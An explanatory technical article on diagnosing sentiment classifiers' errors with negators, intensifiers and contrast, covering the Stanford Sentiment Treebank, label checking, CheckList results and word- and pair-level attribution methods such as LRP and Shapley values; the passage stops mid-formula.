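# Explaining wrong sentiment predictions through negation, intensifiers and other local word interactions

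## How sentiment classifiers read a sentence, and what negators and intensifiers do to it

Sentiment classification sorts text by the opinion it expresses, usually into positive and negative and sometimes into finer grades. Companies use it on reviews of their products, and researchers use it to test how well a program handles the meaning of whole sentences. Since the mid-2010s most sentiment classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a class without an explanation. When the class is wrong, the cause is often how neighbouring words combine, and researchers have developed methods for finding the combination responsible.

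Human raters marked the movie-review sentence "it never fails to engage us" as very positive, but a network examined in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) put it on the negative side. The sentence contains a positive verb, "engage", a strongly negative one, "fails", and a "never" that should reverse "fails". *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) found that the same network correctly called "never engages us" negative, so it could respond to "never" elsewhere. This leaves open why "never" did not reverse "fails" in the longer sentence.

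### The task and the data

Both of those papers use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built it from 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes review excerpts for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, divided the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and the sentences into 215,154 distinct nested phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider. Most experiments reduce the ratings to five classes, from very negative to very positive, or to two, dropping the neutral sentences. The five-class version has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing; the two-class version has 6,920, 872 and 1,821.

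The phrase labels make SST unusually useful for studying errors, because one can compare a network's score for "fails to engage us" with a human rating of the same words. But the raters saw the phrases in random order and without the surrounding sentence, so a label gives the sentiment of a phrase read alone, which can differ from what the phrase contributes to its sentence. Socher and colleagues also noticed that most short phrases are neutral and that strong sentiment tends to build up in longer ones.

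The Yelp dataset of business reviews is larger and coarser, with 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews. Each review has one label, positive for four or five stars and negative for one or two. The reviews average 160 words, and the phrases within them have no labels. IMDB, a collection of 50,000 full-length movie reviews, also has one positive or negative label per review and none for phrases.

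A program can do well on these datasets while ignoring word order. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained a recurrent network that reached 87.2% accuracy on two-class SST, while a logistic regression on word counts reached 83.2%. Large pretrained networks have since scored well above both, but the small gap between these two models means that overall accuracy is a weak guide to whether a network has learned to combine words.

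### Two kinds of network

Both kinds of network start by replacing each word with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned earlier from a large body of text. These vectors do not reliably encode sentiment. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because both words fit the same grammatical slots, and that the neighbours of "n't" included "os" and "ireland". After further training on SST, the neighbours of "bad" became "terrible" and "horrible", and those of "n't" became "not" and "never". The classifier therefore has to learn what a negator is from its sentiment data, which may contain few examples of any particular construction.

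A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network: it goes through the sentence one word at a time and updates a stored state at each step. Let $x_t$ be the vector of the $t$-th word and $h_{t-1}$ the state after the word before it. The update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
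g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ are what training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are therefore gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the state. After the last word, $T$, the network computes one logit per class, a raw score, and turns the logits into probabilities:

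$$
z = W h_T, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}
$$

In the line for $c_t$, both $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on the current word and on everything before it. Multiplying them mixes the influence of the current word with that of the earlier words, so "good" can add something different to the memory after "not" than after "very". Murdoch and colleagues built their explanation method on these mixed terms. The network that misjudged "it never fails to engage us" was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the results.

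A convolutional neural network (CNN) has no running state. In Kim's version a filter, which is a vector of learned weights $w$, slides along the sentence and scores each window of $h$ consecutive words:

$$
c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b), \qquad \hat{c} = \max_i c_i
$$

Here $x_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the word vectors of the window laid end to end, and $f$ is a non-linear function such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The second step, max pooling, keeps only the filter's highest score in the sentence. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each width, so each sentence is reduced to 300 numbers. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. The best variant reached 88.1% on two-class SST.

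Pooling keeps only the highest-scoring window for each filter and discards that window's position. Because windows span at most five words, a filter can process a negator and the word it governs together only if they are no more than four places apart. At greater distances, they can affect each other only when a window containing one replaces a window containing the other as a filter's maximum. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) describes a further weakness, that words at the ends of a sentence fall into fewer windows than words in the middle. A negator at the start of a sentence is therefore at some disadvantage unless the model pads the edges.

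Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention in each layer to rebuild every word's vector from a weighted mixture of all the words in the sentence. A negator can therefore affect a word at any distance, but the design does not guarantee that it does so correctly.

### Negators, intensifiers and "but"

Linguists call words that change the sentiment of their neighbours valence shifters. The idea goes back to Polanyi and Zaenen, whose *Contextual valency shifters* (2006) objected to work that judged a writer's attitude mainly from individual words. Negators are the clearest case. They include "not", "no", "never", "nothing", "nobody", "without" and "lack", as well as phrases that have the same effect but don't look like negation, such as "used to be" in "used to be my favorite".

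The simplest rule is that a negator reverses a word's score, so if "good" is worth +3, "not good" is worth −3. Taboada (2016), in *Sentiment Analysis*, explains that this fails for strong words because "not excellent" would score −5, worse than "not good", and English speakers would not accept that. The alternative is to shift the score by a fixed amount towards the other side. With a shift of four points, "excellent" at +5 becomes "not excellent" at +1, "sleazy" at −3 becomes "not sleazy" at +1, and "horrid" at −5 becomes "not horrid" at −1, which is still negative.

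SST's phrase labels allow a direct test of the two rules. Zhu, Guo and colleagues collected 2,261 pairs of a negator and the phrase it governs for *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (2014), and tried to predict the human rating of the whole from the rating of the phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.280 for random guessing, 0.148 for reversal and 0.145 for a constant shift. Giving each negator its own shift, with separate values for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error only to 0.139. A neural network that also used the phrase's wording reached 0.110. Negation therefore does not follow a fixed rule, and when explaining a wrong prediction, it may be a mistake to assume that the classifier should have flipped the sign.

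People's direct ratings of short phrases also show an asymmetry between positive and negative words. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Modal verbs such as "could" and "might" shifted scores in the same directions, but only about a third as much.

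"Not bad" is a double negative, because a negator applies to a negative word, and its effect is mild. Socher and colleagues make the same point about "not terrible", which means that the movie is less bad than terrible, not that it is good. *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2016) treats "not bad" as neutral, though context can make it a clear recommendation, and raters will differ. "Never fails to engage us" is also a double negative, because "fails" negates "to engage us", but its effect is emphatic. It praises the film more than "it engages us" would. A classifier that learns that two negatives make a weak positive therefore cannot get both "not bad" and "never fails" right.

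A negator's scope, the part of the sentence it affects, often isn't the nearest sentiment word. In "I don't think it's too bad", the negator is in one clause and affects another. A hotel guest who "was never disappointed until now" is disappointed, because "until now" ends the scope of "never". In another of Taboada's examples, "Propaganda doesn't succeed because it is manipulative", the negator applies to the reason for the success, not the success itself.

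A classifier can fail to learn negation because few sentences contain it, but enough do that the failure lowers accuracy. About 14% of the test sentences that Qian and colleagues used contain a negator. Their ordinary bidirectional LSTM reached 79.3% accuracy on a two-class set of movie-review sentences, but only 72.0% on the sentences with negators. On five-class SST, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.8%. Adding a training penalty that made the network's output change at negators and other sentiment-bearing words raised accuracy on the negated sentences to 78.5% and 44.4%, respectively.

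Intensifiers cause fewer errors than negators. The same plain LSTM did better than its average on sentences that contain an intensifier, scoring 83.2% on the two-class set and 48.8% on SST. This is to be expected, since "good" and "very good" are both positive and a model that ignores "very" still gets the two-class label right. Lexicon-based programs, which add up word values from a dictionary, often have intensifiers raise a word's value by a percentage. Taboada uses 15% for "very", 25% for "really" and 100% for "most". A percentage adds more to a strong word than to a weak one, so "very" raises "good" from 3 to 3.45 and "excellent" from 5 to 5.75. Sometimes there is nothing to strengthen, as in "most of us". An intensifier can also create sentiment that neither word has alone. For example, raters found "intrusive" neutral but "simply intrusive" negative.

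The word "but" works on whole clauses. Toosarvandani (2014), in *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, describes a counterexpectational use, in which "but" implies that the second clause runs against what the first would lead one to expect. In a review, the second clause then usually determines the overall opinion, as in "slow and repetitive parts, but it has just enough spice". Socher and colleagues tested models on 131 such sentences, counting a sentence as correct only if the model correctly classified both halves and the phrase formed by "but" and the second half. Their network, which combines words and phrases along the sentence's parse tree, got 41% right, while a classifier based on single words and word pairs got 27%.

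### What an interaction is

All of these effects share a form: the words together do something that they would not do apart. To measure it, feed the model each word on its own, with neutral filler in place of the rest, then feed it the words together, and compare. Write $f(\cdot)$ for the logit of the target class and $\varnothing$ for an input with no words in it. The interaction of words $a$ and $b$ is

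$$
I(a,b) = f(a,b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\varnothing)
$$

In an invented example, two models have "positive" as the target class. The logit for "negative" stays at 0, so each model predicts "positive" whenever its "positive" logit is above 0. The empty input also scores 0, which removes the last term.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Sum of the two words | −2.5 | −2.5 |
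| "not bad" | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| Interaction | 3.5 | 0.2 |

Both models give the same scores to the single words. Model A gives "not bad" a logit of +1.0, a 73% probability of "positive", so its interaction is 1.0 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 3.5. Model B gives the phrase −2.3, or 9%, so its interaction is −2.3 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 0.2. If the reviewer meant "not bad" as praise, model B is wrong, and no list of single-word scores would show where it differs from model A. The size of the interaction matters as well as its sign, because the two words' scores sum to −2.5 and a positive interaction below 2.5 still leaves the prediction negative.

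An intensifier produces a smaller interaction. If "very" scores 0.1, "good" 1.5 and "very good" 2.4, the interaction is 2.4 − 0.1 − 1.5 = 0.8. The correct sign depends on the words involved. It is positive for "very good", as it was for "not bad", but negative for "not good" and "very bad".

A logistic regression on word counts has an interaction of exactly 0 for every pair, because its score is a sum over words. A neural network can produce a non-zero interaction because it applies non-linear steps to combinations of words. For example, a CNN filter might add 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad" in the next position, have a bias of −1.5, and pass the result through a rectifier. Either word alone gives −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0. Together they give 0.5, and if the final layer multiplies this by 7, the filter supplies the whole 3.5 of model A. In an LSTM, the gates and their products can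 have the same effect.

### Three patterns of error

Model B shows a missing interaction. It scores the phrase as little more than the sum of its words' scores, so the negator contributes little beyond its own small score. An interaction that exists but is too weak for the phrase also counts as missing.

An interaction can also have the wrong sign. If a third model gave "not bad" a logit of −3.5 with the same single-word scores, the interaction would be −3.5 + 2.5 = −1.0. The network does combine the two words, but "not" strengthens "bad" as "very" would. This could come from training data in which "not" appears mostly in complaints.

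In the remaining pattern, one strong phrase outweighs the rest of the sentence, which can happen even when the model reads each phrase correctly. For example, given the review "the villain is truly horrible, and the film is not bad", Model A might score "not bad" at +1.0 and "truly horrible" at −4.0, and call the review negative even though "horrible" describes the character. Better handling of "not" would hardly help, since the model already scores "not bad" correctly.

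The patterns can be hard to distinguish by looking only at the prediction. For "it never fails to engage us", Arras and colleagues suspected in 2019 that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" had overshadowed "never". A network in which "never" had no effect on "fails" would also have classified the sentence as negative.

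## Choosing a wrong prediction and confirming that it is wrong

Explanation methods can help tell these patterns apart, but they return scores for any prediction, including a correct one that disagrees with a wrong label. It therefore makes sense to check the label before explaining the error.

### Checking the label

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets and had people check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The share of wrong labels can be much higher among a model's apparent errors, because a correct prediction counts as an error whenever the label is wrong.

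Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, trained four classifiers on each of six datasets, including SST. One used only word counts, one was a bidirectional LSTM, and the other two, ELMo and BERT, were larger networks pretrained on general text. All four misclassified the same 1,113 test sentences. Barnes et al. reread these sentences and judged 277 of the labels (25%) to be wrong, including 91 of the 452 from SST (20%). The share of wrong labels is probably lower among a single model's errors, because a sentence that four different classifiers get wrong is unusually likely to be mislabeled.

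*Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a doubtful SST label. The reviewer writes that what might have seemed "the tiresome rant of an aging filmmaker" "takes a surprising, subtle turn at the midway point". The raters gave this sentence an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly negative, while GPT-4o called it positive. GPT-4o's reading is at least as good as the raters', so anyone trying to explain this "error" would be looking for a fault that may not exist.

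Other sentences have no single correct label. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, asked nine people to rate each of 447 SST test sentences containing a negation or a "but" as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). The average rating contradicted the SST label for 15 sentences and was exactly neutral for 10. If any average from 0.34 to 0.66 counts as neutral, 70 sentences are neutral, about one in six, including "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" (0.56). Kim's CNN was right on 81.3% of the sentences when the researchers left out only the exact ties, and on 87.6% when they kept only sentences with averages below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some of the network's apparent trouble with negation and contrast therefore comes from sentences that people also disagree about.

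A few extra readers are enough for a basic check. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes a rule for rechecking the labels of IMDB and Amazon reviews. The original label stays if at least three workers agree with it, and a new label replaces it if at least three agree on the new one. Reviews without a majority go into a separate group. The check matters more as models improve. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), which is about idiom detection rather than sentiment, human annotators accepted many of the larger models' supposed errors as valid answers.

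Sarcastic sentences can be correctly labeled and still be poor examples for studying word interactions. SST's raters gave "Every sequel you skip will be two hours gained" a very negative average of 0.19, but GPT-4o classified it as positive. The prediction is wrong, but no negator or intensifier explains the error, because the reader has to infer that a film worth skipping is bad. "It never fails to engage us" is a more suitable example because it is neither sarcastic nor ambiguous.

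### Choosing the target class

The network computes a logit for every class, so an explanation needs a target class. Targeting the predicted class shows what led the model to its answer, while targeting the true class shows what in the sentence supported the right answer and what counted against it.

Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the predicted class to understand individual sentences. They found these explanations more helpful, which they attribute to the model being most confident in that class. They base this advice on their experience with the method, not on a measured comparison. In an experiment with a different purpose, they explained the true class, removed the words that counted most against it from misclassified sentences, and measured how much accuracy rose.

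Either choice can mislead, because the prediction depends on how the logits compare. With two classes, the formula for turning logits into probabilities reduces to

$$
p_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(z_{\text{neg}} - z_{\text{pos}})\big)}
$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the logits. Suppose, in an invented example, that "us" adds 0.5 to both logits. The word doesn't affect the prediction, but it looks like evidence for whichever class one picks as the target. If "fails" adds 1.2 to the negative logit and takes 0.4 from the positive one, it shifts the difference by 1.6, and neither logit alone shows the full effect. One can therefore use the difference between the predicted class's logit and the true class's logit as the target, to explain why the model chose one over the other. With five classes, this also helps with errors of strength, such as when a model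 calls a positive sentence very positive.

The removal experiment supports this concern. Arras and colleagues removed words from misclassified sentences and compared the rise in accuracy with that from random removal. The gain over random removal was only about half as large when they chose words by their effect on the true class's logit as when they chose them by their effect on its probability, which takes the competing classes into account. But this comparison favours the probability-based scores, because they come from nearly the same operation as the test.

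The target class, whichever it is, has to stay the same across the sentences being compared. A positive score is evidence for the target class, so a word that supports a negative prediction scores above zero when the target is "negative" and usually below zero when the target is "positive".

### Collecting errors of the same kind

A model can misclassify a single sentence because of a rare word or chance in training. Krishna and colleagues trained Kim's CNN on SST 100 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%, a gap of about 68 test sentences, so some errors must depend on the seed. This doesn't matter to someone explaining a particular model already in use, but a claim about LSTMs in general or about the training data should be based on errors that recur across several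 runs.

The errors should also share a construction. Barnes and colleagues compared negated sentences that the classifiers got right with ones they got wrong. No particular negator was harder than the others, and the average distance between the negator and the sentiment word hardly differed, at 2.5 words in the correct sentences and 2.7 in the wrong ones. But the sentiment word was outside the negator's scope in 80% of the correct sentences and only 25% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negators. Grouping errors by what the negator applies to, with "never fails" alongside "not bad", would therefore be more useful than collecting every error that contains "never".

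The collection should also include correctly classified sentences with the same construction. Arras and colleagues point out that an explanation can look strange because the classifier made an error or because the explanation method is bad, and on a misclassified sentence both are possible. To reduce this ambiguity, they averaged word scores over many short phrases that they selected using the classifier's own predictions, including 213 pairs of a negator and a positive word. Such averages provide a baseline for the errors. Test sentences written for the purpose can fill gaps in the collection.

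### How often negation, intensifiers and contrast are involved

Barnes and colleagues also marked the linguistic features of the sentences that all four classifiers got wrong. They call intensifiers "amplifiers". Reducers are expressions such as "kind of" that weaken sentiment, and shifters are verbs such as "reject" or "miss" that make a positive word more negative, much like negators.

| Feature | Sentences | Share of the 1,113 |
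|---|---|---|
| Mixed positive and negative opinions | 185 | 17% |
| Negation | 97 | 9% |
| Amplifier | 79 | 7% |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | 5% |
| Shifter | 50 | 4% |
| Reducer | 13 | 1% |

A sentence can have several features, and the counts include sentences with wrong labels. Nearly a third of the mixed sentences contain a "but" clause. Idioms (132 sentences) and unusual spelling or hashtags (180) each appear more often than negation. The proportions also depend on the type of text. For example, *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) attributes 22% of the errors in one group of models to statements of fact that imply something good or bad.

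These counts don't show that a feature caused the error. Krishna and colleagues report enough figures for a rough estimate of how many errors negation and contrast cause. Kim's CNN misclassified an average of 255 of the 1,821 SST test sentences, and 89 of those 255 (35%) contained a negation or a "but". However, such sentences make up 24.5% of the test set, and the model would have misclassified some of them anyway. Its error rate was about 20% on these sentences and 12% on the rest. At 12%, it would have made about 54 errors on them instead of 89, so negation and contrast may account for the other 35, or 14% of all errors. Even this may be too high if these sentences are harder in other ways.

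The proportion is small partly because most negations in SST don't decide the label. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) calls a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. It reports 263 sentences with negation in the tuning portion of two-class SST, counting prefixes such as "un-", and judges the negation unimportant in 63% of them. For example, a sentence about "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" has the same label with or without the "un-". About 97 sentences have an important negation, or 11% of the 872 in the tuning portion, so a classifier that ignored every negation but was otherwise perfect would still be about 89% accurate.

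Average scores can hide errors on sentences where negation matters. Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on SST and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications of a class. Its F1 was 0.86 on sentences where the negation was important and 0.95 where it was unimportant. Across all sentences with negation it was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 on sentences without negation.

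Labelled phrases seem to help with these errors. When Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on SST's phrases as well as its sentences, its accuracy on their set of difficult sentences rose from 23.9% to 38.6% for those with negation and from 13.9% to 31.9% for those with an amplifier. Part of the gain is automatic, because the only SST sentences the researchers put in the set were ones that the version trained on sentences alone had got wrong.

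### Failure rates on simple test sentences

Natural reviews contain few sentences in which everything depends on a negator, so Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generated such sentences from templates. Their method, CheckList, tests one language skill at a time and reports how often a model fails. In November 2019 they applied it to commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on two-class SST. The failure rates, in percent, were:

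| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral word | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negator at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words after the negator | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

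For the first and third tests, both "positive" and "neutral" counted as correct, so the results don't depend on whether "not bad" is praise. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on data with no neutral class, so their results on neutral words are weak evidence of how they handle negation. The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the table doesn't show how often these systems failed on real reviews. On the SST tuning sentences that contain negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%.

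These figures describe systems from 2019, but smaller models continued to have the problem. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) reports that negation caused consistent failures in two transformers that scored above 90% on two-class SST.

### Current language models

Large language models do considerably better on simple negated sentences. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) edited 50 chat messages and checked whether the models' answers changed as they should. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o passed 88% to 90% of the negation tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 78% to 88%. When the edits added words such as "really", GPT-4o again passed 88% to 90% and Gemini passed 84% to 94%. Since the models were only 86% to 94% accurate on the original messages, many of the failures may have little to do with the edits. Some of the tests are also debatable. GPT-4o called "I'm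 really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, which the researchers counted as a failure, though many readers would agree with the model.

Messerschmidt and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with SST's human ratings on 150,030 phrases and sentences. For 2,735 of them (1.8%), one rating was positive and the other negative. The human rating was the positive one in 2,505 of these cases. The researchers examined 457 of the disagreements and found that the causes included double negation, sarcasm and missing context.

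Both studies used older models, but newer ones still make mistakes with negation on other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models factual, logical and visual questions with and without a negator. When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. These rates probably don't carry over to sentiment, where the model only has to choose between a few classes rather than come up with a different answer.

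Small recurrent and convolutional networks remain attractive where cost and speed matter. According to *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), the expense of running large language models at scale limits real-time sentiment monitoring in practice. Small networks are occasionally more accurate too. In *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models* (2025), a recurrent network was the most accurate model in French, while ChatGPT or Claude was the most accurate in the other six languages.

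## Scoring single words and pairs of words

After confirming an error and choosing a target class, one can score each word in the sentence for or against that class. Several methods produce such scores, but they can give the same word opposite signs because they compare the sentence with different alternatives.

### Three ways to score a word

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the target class and $x_t$ the vector of the $t$-th word. Gradient times input starts from the slopes $\nabla_{x_t} f$, which measure how fast the logit changes as each number in the word's vector changes. It multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the results:

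$$
R_t = (\nabla_{x_t} f(x))^\top x_t
$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the words. A word's score estimates how much the logit would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as it shrinks. In an LSTM the gradient often changes, because the gates flatten out near 0 and 1.

An older variant squares the slopes and leaves out the input. Its scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. When Arras and colleagues tried it in 2017 with "very negative" as the target class, "thrilling" and "must-see" got comparatively high scores.

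Occlusion, or masking one word at a time, measures the change directly. It replaces the word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and takes the difference:

$$
R_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)
$$

This costs one extra run per word. One can also subtract probabilities instead of logits.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the logit and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. Suppose that a neuron computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has already received the relevance $R_j$ from the layers above. Each of its inputs gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

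$$
R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j
$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one input adds 3 to a neuron and another subtracts 1, the neuron's value is 2, and if its relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. A function such as tanh passes relevance back unchanged, and a neuron that feeds several others receives the sum of the relevance they pass back. The word scores therefore sum to roughly the logit, and the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb the difference.

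An LSTM also multiplies values, and the rule for sums doesn't cover products. In each product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, one factor is a gate between 0 and 1 and the other is the signal that the gate lets through. Arras and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate:

$$
R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j
$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so it receives little relevance from above. Other researchers divide the relevance equally or according to the sizes of the two factors, but those rules did much worse in later comparisons.

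A low LRP score for a negator doesn't prove that the negator had no effect, because the gate rule passes no relevance back through the gates. For example, an LSTM can weaken "good" after "not" by partly closing the input gate when "good" arrives. The only trace of this effect in the LRP scores is a smaller score for "good". "Not" can still receive relevance through the memory and the candidate values, which also depend on earlier words.

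### Typical scores for negators and intensifiers

To find out what LRP scores look like when a network handles these words correctly, Arras and colleagues built short phrases for their 2019 paper. They took the 50 words that their LSTM classified most confidently as positive and the 50 that it classified most confidently as negative. They combined these with 8 negators and 29 intensifiers that the network treated as neutral on their own. Then they averaged the scores over the phrases in which the added word had the expected effect, using the predicted class as the target:

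| Type of phrase | Target class | Average scores | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | "not" 2.5, "good" −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | "very" 1.1, "good" 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | "very" 0.8, "bad" 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | "not" 2.74, "very" −0.34, "good" −2.00 | 1,745 |

The words in the table stand for groups of words. The "not good" row averages over "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", the negators that made at least 40% of the positive words negative. "Not" isn't one of them. In these phrases the negator supplies all the evidence for a negative prediction, while the sentiment word counts against that prediction. An intensifier's score has the same sign as the score of the word it strengthens but is only about a fifth to a quarter as large.

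If a model misreads a phrase like "not good", one can compute the phrase's scores with "negative" as the target and check whether the negator's score is unusually low or the sentiment word's unusually strong compared with these averages. The absolute numbers apply only to this network, so another model needs its own averages.

The averages also don't show how often the network failed. It classified 60% of the pairs of a negator and a positive word as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Adding an intensifier moved only 29% of the positive words up to "very positive" and 24% of the negative words down to "very negative".

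There is no row for "not bad" because the network almost never handled such phrases correctly. It classified 81% of the pairs of a negator and a negative word as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. The same network misread "it never fails to engage us", and Arras and colleagues found no sign in the LRP scores that it had taken "never" into account. That would fit their suspicion that "fails" overshadowed "never", but the network failed on nearly every negated negative word, so it seems not to have learned more generally that a negator can reverse a negative word. The misreading would then be a case of a missing interaction. This evidence is indirect, because the test used two-word phrases rather than sentences and "fails" may not have been one of the 50 negative words.

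LRP scores reflect context to some extent. Arras and colleagues (2017) found that, with "very negative" as the target, "not" and "n't" scored below zero before "horrible" and "waste" but above zero before "funny" and "good". A negator's score therefore includes some of its interaction with the words that follow, but a single number can't separate the interaction's contribution from the negator's own.

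### What a list of word scores leaves out

The invented models A and B give "not bad" logits of +1.0 and −2.3, respectively, for "positive". Masking "not" in model A leaves "bad" at −2.0, so the score of "not" is 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0. Masking "bad" leaves "not" at −0.5, so the score of "bad" is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. According to these scores, both words are evidence that the review is positive.

A positive score for "bad" correctly describes model A, even though the word is negative, because the model's logit would fall if the word were removed. Negative words can also get positive scores in real models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which its model classified as positive. Methods that score one word at a time gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails".

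Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid depending on one particular comparison. Imagine starting from an empty sentence and revealing the words one by one in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the logit when it appears. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the logit when only the words in $S$ are visible, the value of word $i$ is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]
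$$

Two words have only two possible orders. In model A, "not" changes the logit by −0.5 if it comes first and by 3.0 if it comes second, which averages to 1.25. "Bad" changes it by −2.0 or 1.5, which averages to −0.25. In model B, the averages are (−0.5 − 0.3)/2 = −0.4 for "not" and (−2.0 − 1.8)/2 = −1.9 for "bad".

| Score | A: "not" | A: "bad" | B: "not" | B: "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
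| Masking | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Neither masking nor the Shapley method gives the interaction separately, which is 3.5 in model A and 0.2 in model B. The Shapley values add up to the logit, but each word's value includes half of the interaction. In model A, "not" gets −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25 and "bad" gets −2.0 + 1.75 = −0.25. A model with no interaction, in which "not" contributes 1.25 and "bad" contributes −0.25, would have the same Shapley values.

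The masking scores of model A add up to 4.5, which is 3.5 more than the logit. When a sentence has two words and the empty input scores 0, this excess equals their interaction. In a longer sentence, the excess combines the interactions among all the words, so it can show that some words interact but not which ones.

The outputs of real LSTMs differ a good deal from a simple sum of word scores. In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) made thousands of altered versions of individual SST sentences and tried to predict a bidirectional LSTM's output for them. Averaged over sentences in which they detected an interaction, the sum had a mean squared error of 0.101. Adding a term for the strongest interaction reduced the error to 0.056, and adding the other interactions they detected reduced it to 0.024.

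### Scoring a pair by masking

The obvious remedy is to score the pair itself. The interaction $I(a,b)$ defined earlier does this with every other word masked. More generally, one can leave any set of other words $S$ visible and compute the second difference:

$$
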